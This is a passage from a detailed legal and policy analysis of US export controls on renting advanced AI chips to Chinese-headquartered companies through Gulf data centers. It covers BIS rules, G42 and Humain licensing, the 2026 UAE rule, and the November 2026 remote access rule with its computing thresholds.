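BIS gave that reply in the same document in which it created the headquarters test for chip sales. Since November 17, 2023, suppliers have needed a license to ship advanced chips to any company that counts as Chinese under that test. BIS therefore knew that it was restricting Chinese companies' purchases worldwide but not their rentals.

Suppose that a Shenzhen company has a subsidiary in Dubai and wants to use a thousand H100s there. Whether its nationality triggered a license requirement before November 2026 depended on the form of the deal:

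| Arrangement in Dubai | Who receives the chips | License needed because the customer is Chinese? |
|---|---|---|
| The subsidiary buys servers and colocates them | The subsidiary | Yes, since November 2023 |
| An Emirati operator rents out servers that it already has | Nobody new | No |
| The operator sells the servers to the subsidiary when the lease ends | The subsidiary | Yes, for the sale |
| The operator orders new servers for a Chinese tenant that has already signed | The operator | Probably not, but open to argument |

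Critics called the arrangement a loophole mainly because the subsidiary could do the same work on the same chips in the first two cases.

Since November 2023, shipments of advanced chips to the UAE and Saudi Arabia, unlike those to Malaysia, have needed a license regardless of the buyer, unless an exception applied. A license covers only the transaction that the applicant described, and BIS can attach conditions to it. An operator that told BIS its customers would be local banks and then leased the servers to ByteDance could have broken the law even without a rule on remote access. For most chips in the Gulf, whether renting them out was lawful therefore depends more on the license application and conditions than on the lease.

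The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 moved the 2023 requirement, for the most powerful chips, into a new worldwide license requirement. Four months later, BIS announced that it would not enforce the new rule, and companies asked whether the 2023 requirement had lapsed too. BIS answered a year later, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), that it was still enforcing the 2023 requirement. An analysis on Mondaq lists the UAE among the third countries where a Chinese company's subsidiary still needs a license. In June 2026, BIS added in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that the guidance covers servers and other products containing the chips.

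*What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026) reports that lawyers saw the guidance as more of a clarification than a new restriction. Trump administration officials disputed whether there had ever been a gap, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). Tech Times describes an 18-month gap, but only about a year passed between the non-enforcement announcement and the guidance. The dispute concerns chips that Chinese subsidiaries bought during that time, so it does not make renting from an Emirati operator unlawful.

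BIS also said that, until further notice, "bona fide operators" of data centers that otherwise complied with the EAR did not have to stop using or servicing their chips because of the guidance. This seems to protect operators that had obtained chips without a required license, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies that License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. The firm notes that BIS did not define "bona fide operator", and advises operators to review their obligations again when they take on new clients or add capacity.

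The headquarters test is also unclear for some joint ventures. Baker McKenzie points out that BIS has never clarified whether a company can have more than one "ultimate parent". A Riyadh joint venture owned equally by a Saudi fund and a Chinese company might pass or fail, depending on the answer.

### Proposals for customer checks and model controls

The Commerce Department's first detailed proposal on rented computing, in January 2024, would have required American cloud infrastructure (IaaS) providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with malicious cyber activity. The department could then have restricted accounts from particular countries or customers, but the proposal did not itself ban Chinese companies from renting chips.

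The proposal would also have missed Gulf-owned operators. Its duties fell on US providers, and an Emirati company that rents out its own servers in Abu Dhabi is neither a US provider nor a reseller of one. The proposal could have reached a Chinese customer of an American cloud in the UAE, at least if the American company sold the capacity itself rather than through a local subsidiary. But that customer could have avoided the checks by moving to a Gulf-owned competitor.

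A year later, the department had still not finalized the proposal. By then BIS had taken a different approach with the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The rule extended the license requirement for advanced chips to the whole world, with exceptions for favored buyers, and controlled the weights of some AI models for the first time.

The control on weights affected rentals most directly. According to Cleary, it applied to unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Sending such weights abroad would have required a license, which BIS would normally have refused for all but 18 partners. Cleary notes that the rule also covered certain weights produced abroad, so training a model in Abu Dhabi would not necessarily have put it beyond US jurisdiction.

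National Law Review says the BIS rule also presumed that providing certain IaaS to Chinese customers would lead to an unlicensed export of a controlled model's weights. A provider could then have been liable for aiding and abetting the violation, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub. Unlike the customer-identification proposal, this rule could have affected an Emirati operator renting out its own hardware.

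The threshold was high, however. The Shanghai company's run would use only about one thirty-fourth as many operations, and its 1,000 H100s would have to train a single model for about eight years to reach the threshold. The 36,000-chip cluster that ByteDance planned in Malaysia could reach it in about five weeks. The control would therefore have affected a few very large training runs but not most rentals.

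No company ever had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. Its main requirements were due to start in mid-May 2025, 120 days after publication, but BIS announced that same week that it would not enforce them. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS had called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a simpler one. National Law Review concluded at the time that the loophole for infrastructure as a service (IaaS) had reopened and that operators could again use lawfully obtained chips for any purpose, including AI development for China.

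In 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that BIS had not completed the notifications needed to put the non-enforcement policy into effect. Baker McKenzie says this did not change the position of companies following the older rules. The text of the AI Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations until November 2026, but BIS is very unlikely to punish anyone now for breaking it, since BIS says it never enforced the rule.

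### The May 2025 guidance and the bill in Congress

BIS left one restriction on rentals in place when it dropped the AI Diffusion Rule. In a policy statement of May 13, 2025, it explained how existing end-use controls could apply to training AI models for Chinese-headquartered parties. A supplier or operator could need a license if it knew that the model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The restriction covered shipments to foreign IaaS providers as well as chips they already had, because using those chips this way could count as an in-country transfer.

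The guidance applied to Gulf-owned operators, but only for a small set of customers. It did not cover renting chips to a Chinese company for a shopping assistant or an ordinary language model, but it did cover an operator that knew its customer was working for a military intelligence agency, even if the chips never left the data center. Other cases are harder to judge because the same language model can answer shoppers' questions and sort intercepted messages. A customer's use of a general-purpose model does not by itself give an operator "knowledge" of a military use, but a defense contract in the customer's files might.

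BIS could also act without proving a violation. Foreign companies risked being added to the Entity List if they trained models for Chinese-headquartered parties and those models could support such uses, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. For an operator that depends on Nvidia deliveries, being listed could be worse than a fine, so even a lawful rental could be a bad commercial risk.

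Congress tried to address this through the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department control remote access under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind the EAR. The department could then require a license for a Chinese company to use a controlled chip over the internet, even if no chip was shipped or transferred. Ownership of the data center would not matter, so the same rules would apply to Emirati and American operators.

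An earlier version of the bill passed the House of Representatives in September 2024 but did not become law. The House passed the current version by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. Li reported the vote under the headline *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, which was premature because a vote in one chamber does not change the law. Even if enacted, the bill would mostly give the department a power that it would still have to exercise by writing rules.

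The bill does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. PYMNTS reports that legislation to widen regulators' authority over remote access is pending. In November, BIS acted without the bill by requiring a license for the chips in a data center rather than for each customer's access to them.

### The dispute over past rentals

The November 2026 rule has reopened the question of whether earlier rentals were lawful. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS uses the rule to make "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier deployments that gave Chinese-headquartered companies remote access. Wiley Rein states that US export controls did not bar data centers from providing such access before the rule.

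A case against a rental from before November 2026 would have to rest on the older regulations, which offer some support because they define an in-country transfer as a change in end use or end user. If an Emirati operator leases 125 servers to a Chinese company for two years, that company arguably becomes the servers' end user. The lease would then be a transfer to a Chinese-headquartered company and would have needed a license since November 2023. This argument is much stronger for a bare-metal lease, where the customer controls even the operating system, than for an hour on a shared cloud machine.

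BIS did not act as if every lease to a Chinese company were already a transfer that needed a license. In 2023, it was still considering how to deal with IaaS in the same document that created the headquarters requirement. Its May 2025 guidance covered training AI models for weapons and military intelligence, uses it would hardly have needed to single out if all such leases had already required a license.

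The other possible argument is that the license requirement covers chips an operator bought with a Chinese tenant in mind. In the May 2026 guidance, BIS wrote that the requirement applies to chips "for" Chinese-headquartered entities, whereas Baker McKenzie describes the 2023 requirement as covering exports "to" such entities. The word "for" could cover chips that are intended for a tenant but never shipped to it. This reading is a greater risk for an operator that orders racks to fill a signed contract with a Chinese company than for one that rents out idle servers.

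In the Southeast Asian cases, INF Tech was reportedly the known user of the racks that Indosat bought, and Alibaba's subsidiary gave Megaspeed's Malaysian unit money as well as business. If a customer chooses the hardware, pays for it in advance and has the right to buy it later, the operator starts to look like an agent who received the chips on the customer's behalf. But one preposition in guidance from 2026 is weak support for penalizing a purchase made in 2025, especially when BIS presented that guidance as a restatement of the old rule.

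BIS's description of the new rule also favors the operators. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS says it is establishing "new restrictions" and calls the control a "logical extension" of existing ones. An extension normally covers something that the earlier control did not. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chairman, Representative John Moolenaar, spoke of loopholes that China had been exploiting "for years." McQue's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) also describes the rule as closing a loophole. Neither Moolenaar's account nor McQue's is a legal authority, but both imply that the old rules did not prohibit the practice.

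An ordinary lease of servers that an operator already owned was therefore very probably lawful if the operator had complied with its own licenses and knew of no weapons or military intelligence use. The legal risk is greater where the Chinese customer financed the hardware or could take ownership of it. A court would have to decide the closer cases, but they might never reach one, since companies that depend on US chips have strong reasons to settle with BIS.

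### What the dispute means for existing contracts

Even a weak claim can leave an operator at legal risk for years. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving that a company meant to break the rules, and the government generally has five years to bring a case. A lease that began in early 2024 could therefore lead to a case in 2029. PYMNTS reports that a proposal in Congress would extend the period to ten years.

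Operators should keep the chip licenses and purchase orders for their old rentals, and any messages showing what they knew about the tenant when they ordered the hardware. If those records reveal a likely violation, such as a tenant that a license condition excluded, the operator can disclose it to BIS voluntarily, which often reduces the penalty. BIS referred companies to this procedure in its May 2026 guidance, which is a possible sign of closer enforcement, according to the analysis on Mondaq.

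A lease that was lawful when signed can become unlawful to continue. Operators that keep serving Chinese customers above the new rule's threshold without a license after the 90-day period ends on February 17, 2027, may "face future export restrictions". Such restrictions would threaten their future supply of chips, but that wording does not by itself make their earlier service a violation. Losing that supply would be a severe punishment for a Gulf operator with several more years of construction ahead.

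Some contracts run past the deadline, such as Megaspeed's agreement with Alibaba's subsidiary, which lasts until March 2028. If a lease allows the operator to suspend service when US export law changes, the operator can stop without owing damages for the remaining term. Otherwise, it may have to choose between a claim from its customer and a dispute with BIS. The contract's governing law will then matter, because an Emirati or English court will not necessarily accept a US regulation as an excuse for breaking the contract.

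Morrison Foerster advises affected companies to assess their enforcement risk and consider raising objections with BIS, which is accepting comments until January 19, 2027. An operator negotiating a license for an existing tenant should describe the earlier service carefully. It can apply to continue without conceding that it needed a license before.

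## What the UAE and Saudi Arabia agreed to in return for chips

Any promise that a Gulf data center operator made to Washington about its customers is normally part of the US approval under which its chips arrived. Anyone judging a rental there should find out which company received the servers, in which country, and when, before reading the lease. These facts usually identify the approval, and the seller's invoice and shipping papers should contain them.

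The US government has approved chip exports to the Gulf through confidential licenses for particular companies and, since July 2026, through a published rule for the UAE. The rule does not require customer screening. Officials and companies have mentioned screening in connection with these deals, mostly in a sentence or two, but have kept the detailed terms secret.

### Licenses since November 2023

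Until 2023, Gulf companies could generally buy advanced AI chips without US permission. In August 2023, Nvidia disclosed that it needed licenses for some sales in the Middle East, and BIS introduced a general license requirement for the Gulf in November. An H100 server that reached Abu Dhabi in the spring of 2023 therefore probably came without license conditions, and its operator may never have promised the US government anything about who would use the server.

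For later deliveries, the license holder is usually the exporter, such as Nvidia, a server maker or an American cloud company. Under the EAR, the holder must tell the other parties which conditions apply to them. An operator in Riyadh should therefore have its conditions in writing. The public cannot see them, but a reviewer can ask the operator for a copy. A refusal proves little by itself, since licenses also contain commercial secrets, but the reviewer then cannot confirm that the rental is allowed.

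The law firm Covington explains that the AI Diffusion Rule did not interrupt this license requirement in practice. Nearly every advanced chip that lawfully entered the Gulf between November 2023 and July 2026 should therefore have had a license.

### Microsoft's investment in G42

G42 had to distance itself from China to get large numbers of American chips. Bloomberg Law's *G42 Made Secret Pact to Divest From China Before Microsoft Deal* (2024) reports, citing people familiar with the talks, that G42 reached an unpublished understanding with BIS in 2023 under which it would reduce its presence in China or face possible punitive measures.

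Microsoft announced its investment in G42 in April 2024. G42 removed its Huawei equipment for the $1.5 billion deal, according to The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. The companies said a binding agreement with assurances to the U.S. and UAE governments backed the partnership. They did not publish the agreement, so any customer-screening terms in it are secret.

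It is unclear whether G42's break with China applies to Chinese tenants. The company cut off business ties with Chinese firms in November 2023, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). Taken literally, that would rule out leasing to a Chinese AI developer. But this is a journalist's summary, and it is not enough to establish whether G42 made a lasting commitment or only ended its existing relationships. The known terms of G42's understanding with BIS mostly concern the company's own holdings and presence in China.

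Some in Congress doubt that the break was complete. Minority staff of the Senate Banking Committee cited press reports that G42 had tried to obscure its ties by moving Chinese holdings to a new investment firm, so their account is not independent evidence. If the reports are right, the holdings matter for customer screening, because an operator may be less strict with a tenant partly owned by a sister company.

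Microsoft also obtained licenses for chips that it runs itself in the UAE. Microsoft says its earlier licenses let it build up the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, in a mix of A100s, H100s and H200s. In September 2025, the Commerce Department approved the equivalent of 60,400 more A100s, in the form of GB300s. A GB300 is about eight times as fast as an A100 in 16-bit arithmetic, so if Microsoft used that comparison, the second approval covers about 7,500 physical chips.

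Microsoft says its earlier licenses had conditions covering cybersecurity, national security and "other technology", and its later ones required updated and stringent safeguards. Either set of conditions could include limits on Chinese customers, but Microsoft's descriptions don't mention any. A reviewer looking at a rental from Microsoft in Abu Dhabi would have to ask the company whether such limits apply.

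### The May 2025 framework

The United States and the UAE agreed on a broader technology framework during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025. Most public information about it comes from official summaries, which differ in how much detail they include about customers.

The U.S. Department of Commerce published the most specific commitment when the presidents unveiled the 5-gigawatt campus. It announced that the two countries would "work together to enhance Know-Your-Customer protocols" governing access to the computing resources, which are "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

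This seems to prevent a Chinese developer from leasing part of the campus directly, unless it is approved as a cloud provider. But cloud providers sell computing to others, and the statement does not specify which customers they may accept. The enhanced protocols might specify this, but neither government has released them. The statement also covers only the campus, while G42 and Microsoft have chips at other sites in the UAE.

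The US Commerce Department's shorter summary, *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, mentions joint commitments to protect technology but not customer screening. It provided for a working group to be formed within 30 days to implement the framework and monitor progress.

According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025), the UAE promised to bring its national security regulations closer to those of the United States, with "strong protections" against the diversion of American technology. It also promised to invest in, build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE.

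A promise to prevent diversion does not necessarily exclude Chinese tenants. Diversion means that a party gets or uses chips when the license or rule does not allow it, and in May 2025 US rules mostly allowed Chinese companies to rent chips remotely. An Emirati operator could have leased servers to a Shanghai company without breaking the promise, unless its own license forbade it.

Al Otaiba (2025), the UAE's ambassador to Washington, wrote in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* that approved Emirati organizations would follow physical and cybersecurity protocols under a "Regulated Technology Environment". The protocols involve regular audits, third-party validation and active oversight by both governments, and are meant to prevent diversion and "unauthorized access". That phrase could cover remote use, but the ambassador did not explain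 who decides which customers are authorized.

The best-known figures for the deal come only from press reports. Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025) cites a Bloomberg report that the UAE might import 500,000 advanced chips a year through 2027, with one-fifth for G42 and the rest for American companies building data centers there. The governments were still negotiating at the time. Reuters' sources also gave 500,000 a year, but KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, which carries the Reuters story, notes that the official statements did not mention such an allowance, so Gulf operators cannot rely on the figure as a quota.

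### The November 2025 authorizations

American companies received the first licenses under the new arrangement. Semafor reported that in October 2025 the United States approved chip exports to the UAE for companies such as Oracle, but not for G42. G42 responded by promoting its security measures, which it said its engineers had designed to "meet and exceed license conditions".

The clearest public description of customer screening at a Gulf operator comes from Semafor, which reports that G42 thoroughly screens customers, workers and visitors, and that Chinese nationals may not work at its data centers. G42 also monitors activity inside the facilities in real time, and changes in computing levels might reveal that a customer is building a model large enough to raise security concerns.

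None of this amounts to a public ban on Chinese customers. The ban on Chinese staff would not affect the Shanghai company in the hypothetical lease, since its engineers never enter the building. Semafor does not report what G42 checks when it screens customers or what would lead it to refuse one. G42 was seeking licenses at the time, so it had good reason to make its safeguards sound strict.

On November 19, the Commerce Department authorized exports to both G42 and Humain (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). Each company may receive the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. At roughly 3 kilowatts per chip, that many would require about 105 megawatts, just over half of the first 200 megawatts planned for the Abu Dhabi campus. The allotment is about a third of the 100,000 chips a year that earlier press reports implied for G42.

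The approvals depend on both companies meeting "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. The department did not list the requirements but said that BIS was "engaging with the companies" about them, which may mean that some details were not yet settled. In January 2026, the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* discussed publicizing the requirements as part of a clearer roadmap for Gulf chip exports.

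G42's Regulated Technology Environment would govern the newly licensed chips, according to the company release in AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*.

On its website, G42 describes the environment as a secure computing framework that it developed with guidance from both governments. The company lists controls on physical and digital access, personnel screening, continuous monitoring and the separation of regulated systems. Semafor reported that G42 also screens customers, but the website does not list this. The environment's full rules are not public, so the two accounts are hard to reconcile.

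G42 has since said it intends to give regulators more information. A "common operating picture" would continuously show where the chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorized, and cryptographic tools would track how much computing customers use. The Next Web describes G42 as having built US-specified monitoring into its data centers in February 2026. But that spring the State Department said that G42 and its partners were still "exploring" the common operating picture, though it called the Regulated Technology Environment "already operational," according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

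Much less is known about Humain's obligations. The Commerce Department applied the same phrase to both companies, but their conditions may differ.

### What the UAE rule changed

The UAE rule is the only one of these instruments whose full text is public. BIS published it in the Federal Register in July 2026 as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, and it took effect on July 10.

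The rule removed the UAE from groups D:3 and D:4 and added it to A:5, a group of countries that qualify for more license exceptions. Moving to A:5 would normally have ended the license requirement for advanced chips, because BIS excludes A:5 countries from it. BIS kept the requirement for the UAE anyway and then exempted the recipients on a new list, Supplement No. 8 to Part 740 of the EAR:

- UAE government agencies may receive advanced chips without a license. This includes the defense ministry and armed forces, but not state-owned corporations, contractors or grantees.
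- G42, including G42 Cloud Technology, and its cloud company Core42 may also receive the chips.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI may receive them in the UAE, as may their subsidiaries.

The government agencies and American companies can also use License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization, which covers other sensitive goods. For example, an American company can use it to bring in thermal cameras to guard a data center. G42 and Core42 cannot use this exception.

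An exporter has to check that the exact recipient is on the list. The approval of an American company extends to its subsidiaries, but BIS did not include similar wording for G42, so an unlisted G42 subsidiary may not qualify. The list has an address column to help exporters identify the Emirati companies, but BIS left it blank.

#### Is a tenant an end user?

The exemption applies only if the ultimate consignee (the company that finally receives the chips) and "all end users" are on the list. If a tenant counted as an end user, G42 would need a license for chips it planned to lease to any unlisted company, including an Emirati hospital.

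A remote customer is probably not an end user under the EAR, which define an end user as the person abroad who "receives and ultimately uses" the item. A remote customer uses a server without receiving it. BIS also put several cloud companies on the list, which would make little sense if they could not rent out the chips. As under the older rules, it is more plausible that the customer is the end user when it has a bare-metal lease of servers that the operator bought for that customer alone.

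The exemption depends on who receives and uses the chips, so the purchaser may be a different, unlisted company. The source of the money therefore needs a separate check. If a Chinese customer finances servers that Core42 receives, delivery papers naming Core42 are not enough to determine whether the transaction needs a license.

#### No customer terms in the exemption

A license can limit how many chips a company receives and require it to report on their use. The UAE rule lets listed companies receive chips without a license, a numerical limit, or any customer-screening terms. Chips that G42 received under its November 2025 authorization presumably remain subject to that authorization's conditions. Chips that arrived after July 10, 2026 could be free of those conditions, even in the next rack, unless G42 has a separate, unpublished agreement with the US government.

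The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) justifies the country's upgraded export control status partly by its commitment to prevent diversion and misuse. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that some Emirati companies had already developed compliance frameworks to meet the requirements of earlier authorizations. The law firm expects these frameworks to shape what Washington asks of other companies in the region. G42 therefore has reason to keep its safeguards, but the published rule does not require it to.

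Covington notes that the exemption also leaves in force the older controls on end uses and on recipients headquartered in China. Core42 can receive servers without a license, but it cannot pass them on to the Dubai subsidiary of a Shenzhen company under its own approval. Critics worry more about remote use. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, for example, warns that the rule may make remote access easier for China.

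#### What happens on April 6, 2027

The authorization for G42 and Core42 expires automatically on April 6, 2027, "absent subsequent notice by BIS". The American companies and UAE government agencies have no such deadline.

In its introduction to the rule, BIS says the two Emirati companies will have to apply to keep their status if they fail to "become U.S. companies" by that date. Morgan Lewis points out that the rule does not define that phrase. It could mean moving the head office, incorporating in the United States or selling a majority of the shares to Americans. The regulatory text on expiry does not mention becoming American, so G42 would be unwise to restructure without getting written confirmation from BIS.

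G42 executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by The Next Web. The form of any deal would affect Chinese customers, because some US controls restrict the services that "U.S. persons" may provide, including support for certain AI training. That term covers companies organized under US law but generally not Emirati companies with American shareholders.

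If G42 applies instead, the Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. BIS then has five days to notify the company. G42 would have to apply by about March 2 to be reasonably sure of an answer before the deadline. BIS judges commercial applicants case by case, partly on their compliance record, so a dispute over a Chinese tenant that winter could hurt G42's application.

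Expiry would end new license-free deliveries, but the rule does not require G42 to return or switch off the chips it already has. A lease under which G42 has promised to add servers later is at greater risk, because G42 might need a license for the second half of a cluster after receiving the first half without one.

#### Who in the UAE still needs a license

BIS says it intends to "favorably review" license applications for chips and servers involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company focused on AI. This gives MGX a better chance of getting licenses than most applicants. Morgan Lewis notes that the statement is not in the regulatory text and does not authorize any delivery by itself, so MGX still needs licenses.

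Any company in the UAE that is not on the list, including state-owned telecom companies and private data center operators, must also get a license or ask BIS to add it to the list. If a ministry receives servers without a license and then hands them to a state-owned cloud company, that transfer needs its own approval.

### Saudi Arabia and the smaller Gulf states

Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman remain in D:4, and advanced chips sent to them generally need a license. The UAE's list doesn't apply in those countries. Amazon can receive GB300s in Dubai without a license, but it would need one to send the same servers to its data centers in Bahrain. Morgan Lewis called the UAE's treatment a "bespoke model" in July 2026 and expects it to serve as a template if Washington considers similar treatment for other Gulf states.

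Among these five countries, Saudi Arabia has the clearest public approval because the Commerce Department announced Humain's authorization, though this does not cover other Saudi operators. The department does not normally publicize individual licenses, so the absence of a similar announcement for Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain or Oman is weak evidence that operators there lack them. An operator has to produce its license or explain why it did not need one.

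Humain's authorization is also limited to 35,000 GB300 chips, or fewer if the chips are faster. Its October 2026 plan for about 27,000 more chips would leave room for only about 8,000 others, assuming that all are GB300s and that no later approval has raised the limit. Humain may therefore need another license to fill even a small part of its planned 6 gigawatts, and BIS could then add or tighten conditions on customers.

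Humain's pledge not to build on Chinese technology applies to its suppliers and, as Marks pointed out, does not exclude Chinese tenants. Excluding them would take a separate commitment, perhaps in the license or in a contract with an American partner. Humain has not publicly made one.

The question already matters in practice because Humain sells computing abroad. AMD chips that went live in Saudi Arabia in 2026 serve Humain's customers "in the Kingdom and beyond", according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). The announcement does not identify the customers as Chinese.

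### Tracing the servers behind one lease

A single cluster can contain chips that arrived under different approvals. Suppose Core42 owns all 125 servers that the Shanghai company uses in Abu Dhabi, and received them in three batches.

The first 60 servers arrived in the spring of 2023, before the general license requirement, and probably have no license conditions. Another 40 arrived in late 2024 under a license. Core42 should have that license's conditions in writing, and the reviewer needs to check whether they restrict foreign customers or require reports about them. The last 25 arrived in September 2026 under the UAE rule, which has no customer-screening terms.

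If the 2024 license forbids Chinese-headquartered users, Core42 could offer at most the other 85 servers, and only if the remaining US controls allow it. The reviewer should also ask whether any of the servers had a previous owner in the UAE. A sale between two Emirati companies is an in-country transfer, so the first company's approval does not automatically cover the second.

The duties below are those that come with each approval. They are separate from the due-diligence duty in the remote access rule.

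| Operator | Approval for advanced chips | Duty to screen customers | Is the duty public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies | No license needed since July 10, 2026 | None in the UAE rule | The rule is public |
| G42 and Core42, chips received under licenses | Individual licenses, including the November 2025 authorization for G42 | Unknown; G42 reportedly screens customers | No, only general descriptions |
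| G42 and Core42, chips received since July 10, 2026 | No license needed until April 6, 2027, unless BIS extends this | None in the UAE rule; any separate agreement is unknown | The rule is public, a separate agreement would not be |
| Listed American companies in the UAE | Licenses before July 10, 2026; none needed since | Unknown for licensed chips; none in the UAE rule | License conditions are secret, the rule is public |
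| Cloud providers at the 5-gigawatt Abu Dhabi campus | Depends on who receives the chips | Know-your-customer protocols that the two governments promised to enhance | The promise is public, the protocols are not |
| MGX | Individual licenses, with favorable review | Depends on the license | No |
| Other companies in the UAE, including state-owned ones | Individual licenses, unless BIS adds them to the list | Depends on the license | No |
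| Humain | November 2025 authorization and any later licenses | Unknown; "rigorous security and reporting requirements" apply | No |
| Other operators in Saudi Arabia, and all operators in Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman | Individual licenses | Depends on the license | No |

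## Applying the November 2026 rule to a Gulf data center

A Gulf operator that starts renting more than about 760 H100s to a Chinese company now needs a US license. The requirement is in section 744.24 of the EAR, which BIS added through its remote access rule on November 19, 2026. It applies in both Abu Dhabi and Riyadh, and it covers chips the operator received without a license.

The rule covers data centers "wherever located", so being in the Gulf does not exempt an operator. BIS uses the list of countries under US arms embargoes to identify the customers, not the data centers. A news article, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), could lead a Gulf operator to think it is exempt, because it describes restrictions on data centers in embargoed countries, which would leave out the UAE and Saudi Arabia. The rule also calls AI "Super Intelligence",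 or SI, following an executive order, so its "advanced SI semiconductors" are advanced AI chips.

A reviewer can apply the tests below in order. This rule requires no license if a rental fails any of the first four tests or qualifies for the exemption in the fifth. The conditions of the operator's own licenses and the older end-use controls still apply.

### Covered chips

The first test is usually the easiest. According to Morrison Foerster, section 744.24 covers the chips in entry 3A090 and the computers in entry 4A090, along with related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold on its own. It also covers products whose classification ends in ".z", a label BIS uses for goods that have the same class of computing power but belong under another entry, often because they contain encryption. The A100, H100, H200, B200 and GB300 all meet this test, as do AMD's comparable chips.

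Building the chips into a foreign-made product does not avoid the control. Under the ordinary de minimis rule, such a product can fall outside the EAR if controlled US parts make up only a small share of its value, usually up to 25 percent. But reexporters and transferors cannot rely on this rule if they know of a use that section 744.24 restricts, according to Morrison Foerster. If a Saudi manufacturer put American chips into its own servers, the control would still cover those chips, however little they contributed to the price. The control does set a minimum amount of computing.

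### Knowledge

The requirement applies when the person who ships or transfers the chips has "knowledge" of the restricted use at the time of the transaction. As elsewhere in the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability of that use. If a supplier sends servers to Riyadh for Saudi banks and the operator finds a Chinese tenant a year later, the supplier did not have that knowledge when it shipped the servers, but the operator has it when it signs the lease.

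BIS says that data centers and chip exporters must "perform robust due diligence on their customers", including on any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in D:5 countries or Macau. An operator therefore cannot protect itself by not asking questions.

The control also covers "direct or indirect access", which brings in resellers. Suppose a European cloud company leases 5,000 chips in Riyadh and resells access to 1,000 of them to the Shanghai company. The Riyadh data center is still providing the computing. Whether its operator needs a license depends mostly on what it knows about its customer's customers, and the phrase "robust due diligence" suggests the operator has to ask about them.

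### The customer's headquarters

The third test is the headquarters test from the 2023 chip rules. BIS's control covers access "to or for" a company that meets this test. If a Singaporean contractor rents chips in its own name to train a model for a Beijing client, the rental is not exempt just because the contractor is based in Singapore.

The rule mainly targets Chinese companies, but D:5 includes more than 20 countries, by Johnson's count. Among them are Iraq and Lebanon, whose banks and telecom companies are natural customers for a Gulf data center. Few of these businesses would need hundreds of advanced chips, but an operator that screens only for Chinese customers would miss one that did.

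An operator might learn through due diligence that a Chinese investor owns 40 percent of a customer with a real head office in Singapore. That stake does not trigger the license requirement as BIS describes it, because neither the customer nor an ultimate parent is headquartered in a listed country. The stake still gives the operator a reason to find out who the computing is for.

### The 12 million TPP threshold

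The control applies only to "significant" computing, which means more than 12 million TPP. The number of chips this allows depends on the model, and Nvidia's data sheets give the necessary speeds:

| Chip | Highest dense speed | TPP per chip | Chips that reach 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second | 4,992 | About 2,400 |
| H100 or H200 | 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second | 15,832 | About 760 |
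| GB200 | 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second | 40,000 | 300 |
| GB300 | 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second | 60,000 | 200 |

These figures count each Blackwell processor separately. Nvidia also calls a module with two of these processors a GB200, so an operator that counts modules would reach the threshold at 150.

The GB300 uses up the allowance faster than its value for training would suggest. It is no faster than the GB200 in 16-bit arithmetic but much faster in 4-bit, and the rule counts the highest result at any precision. This matters in the Gulf because the 2025 authorizations for G42 and Humain are stated in GB300s. Two hundred GB300s are less than 0.6 percent of either company's allotment of 35,000.

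Operators usually lease this hardware in whole servers or racks. A Chinese tenant could lease up to 94 eight-chip H100 servers without exceeding the threshold. It could instead lease up to four 72-chip GB200 racks or two GB300 racks.

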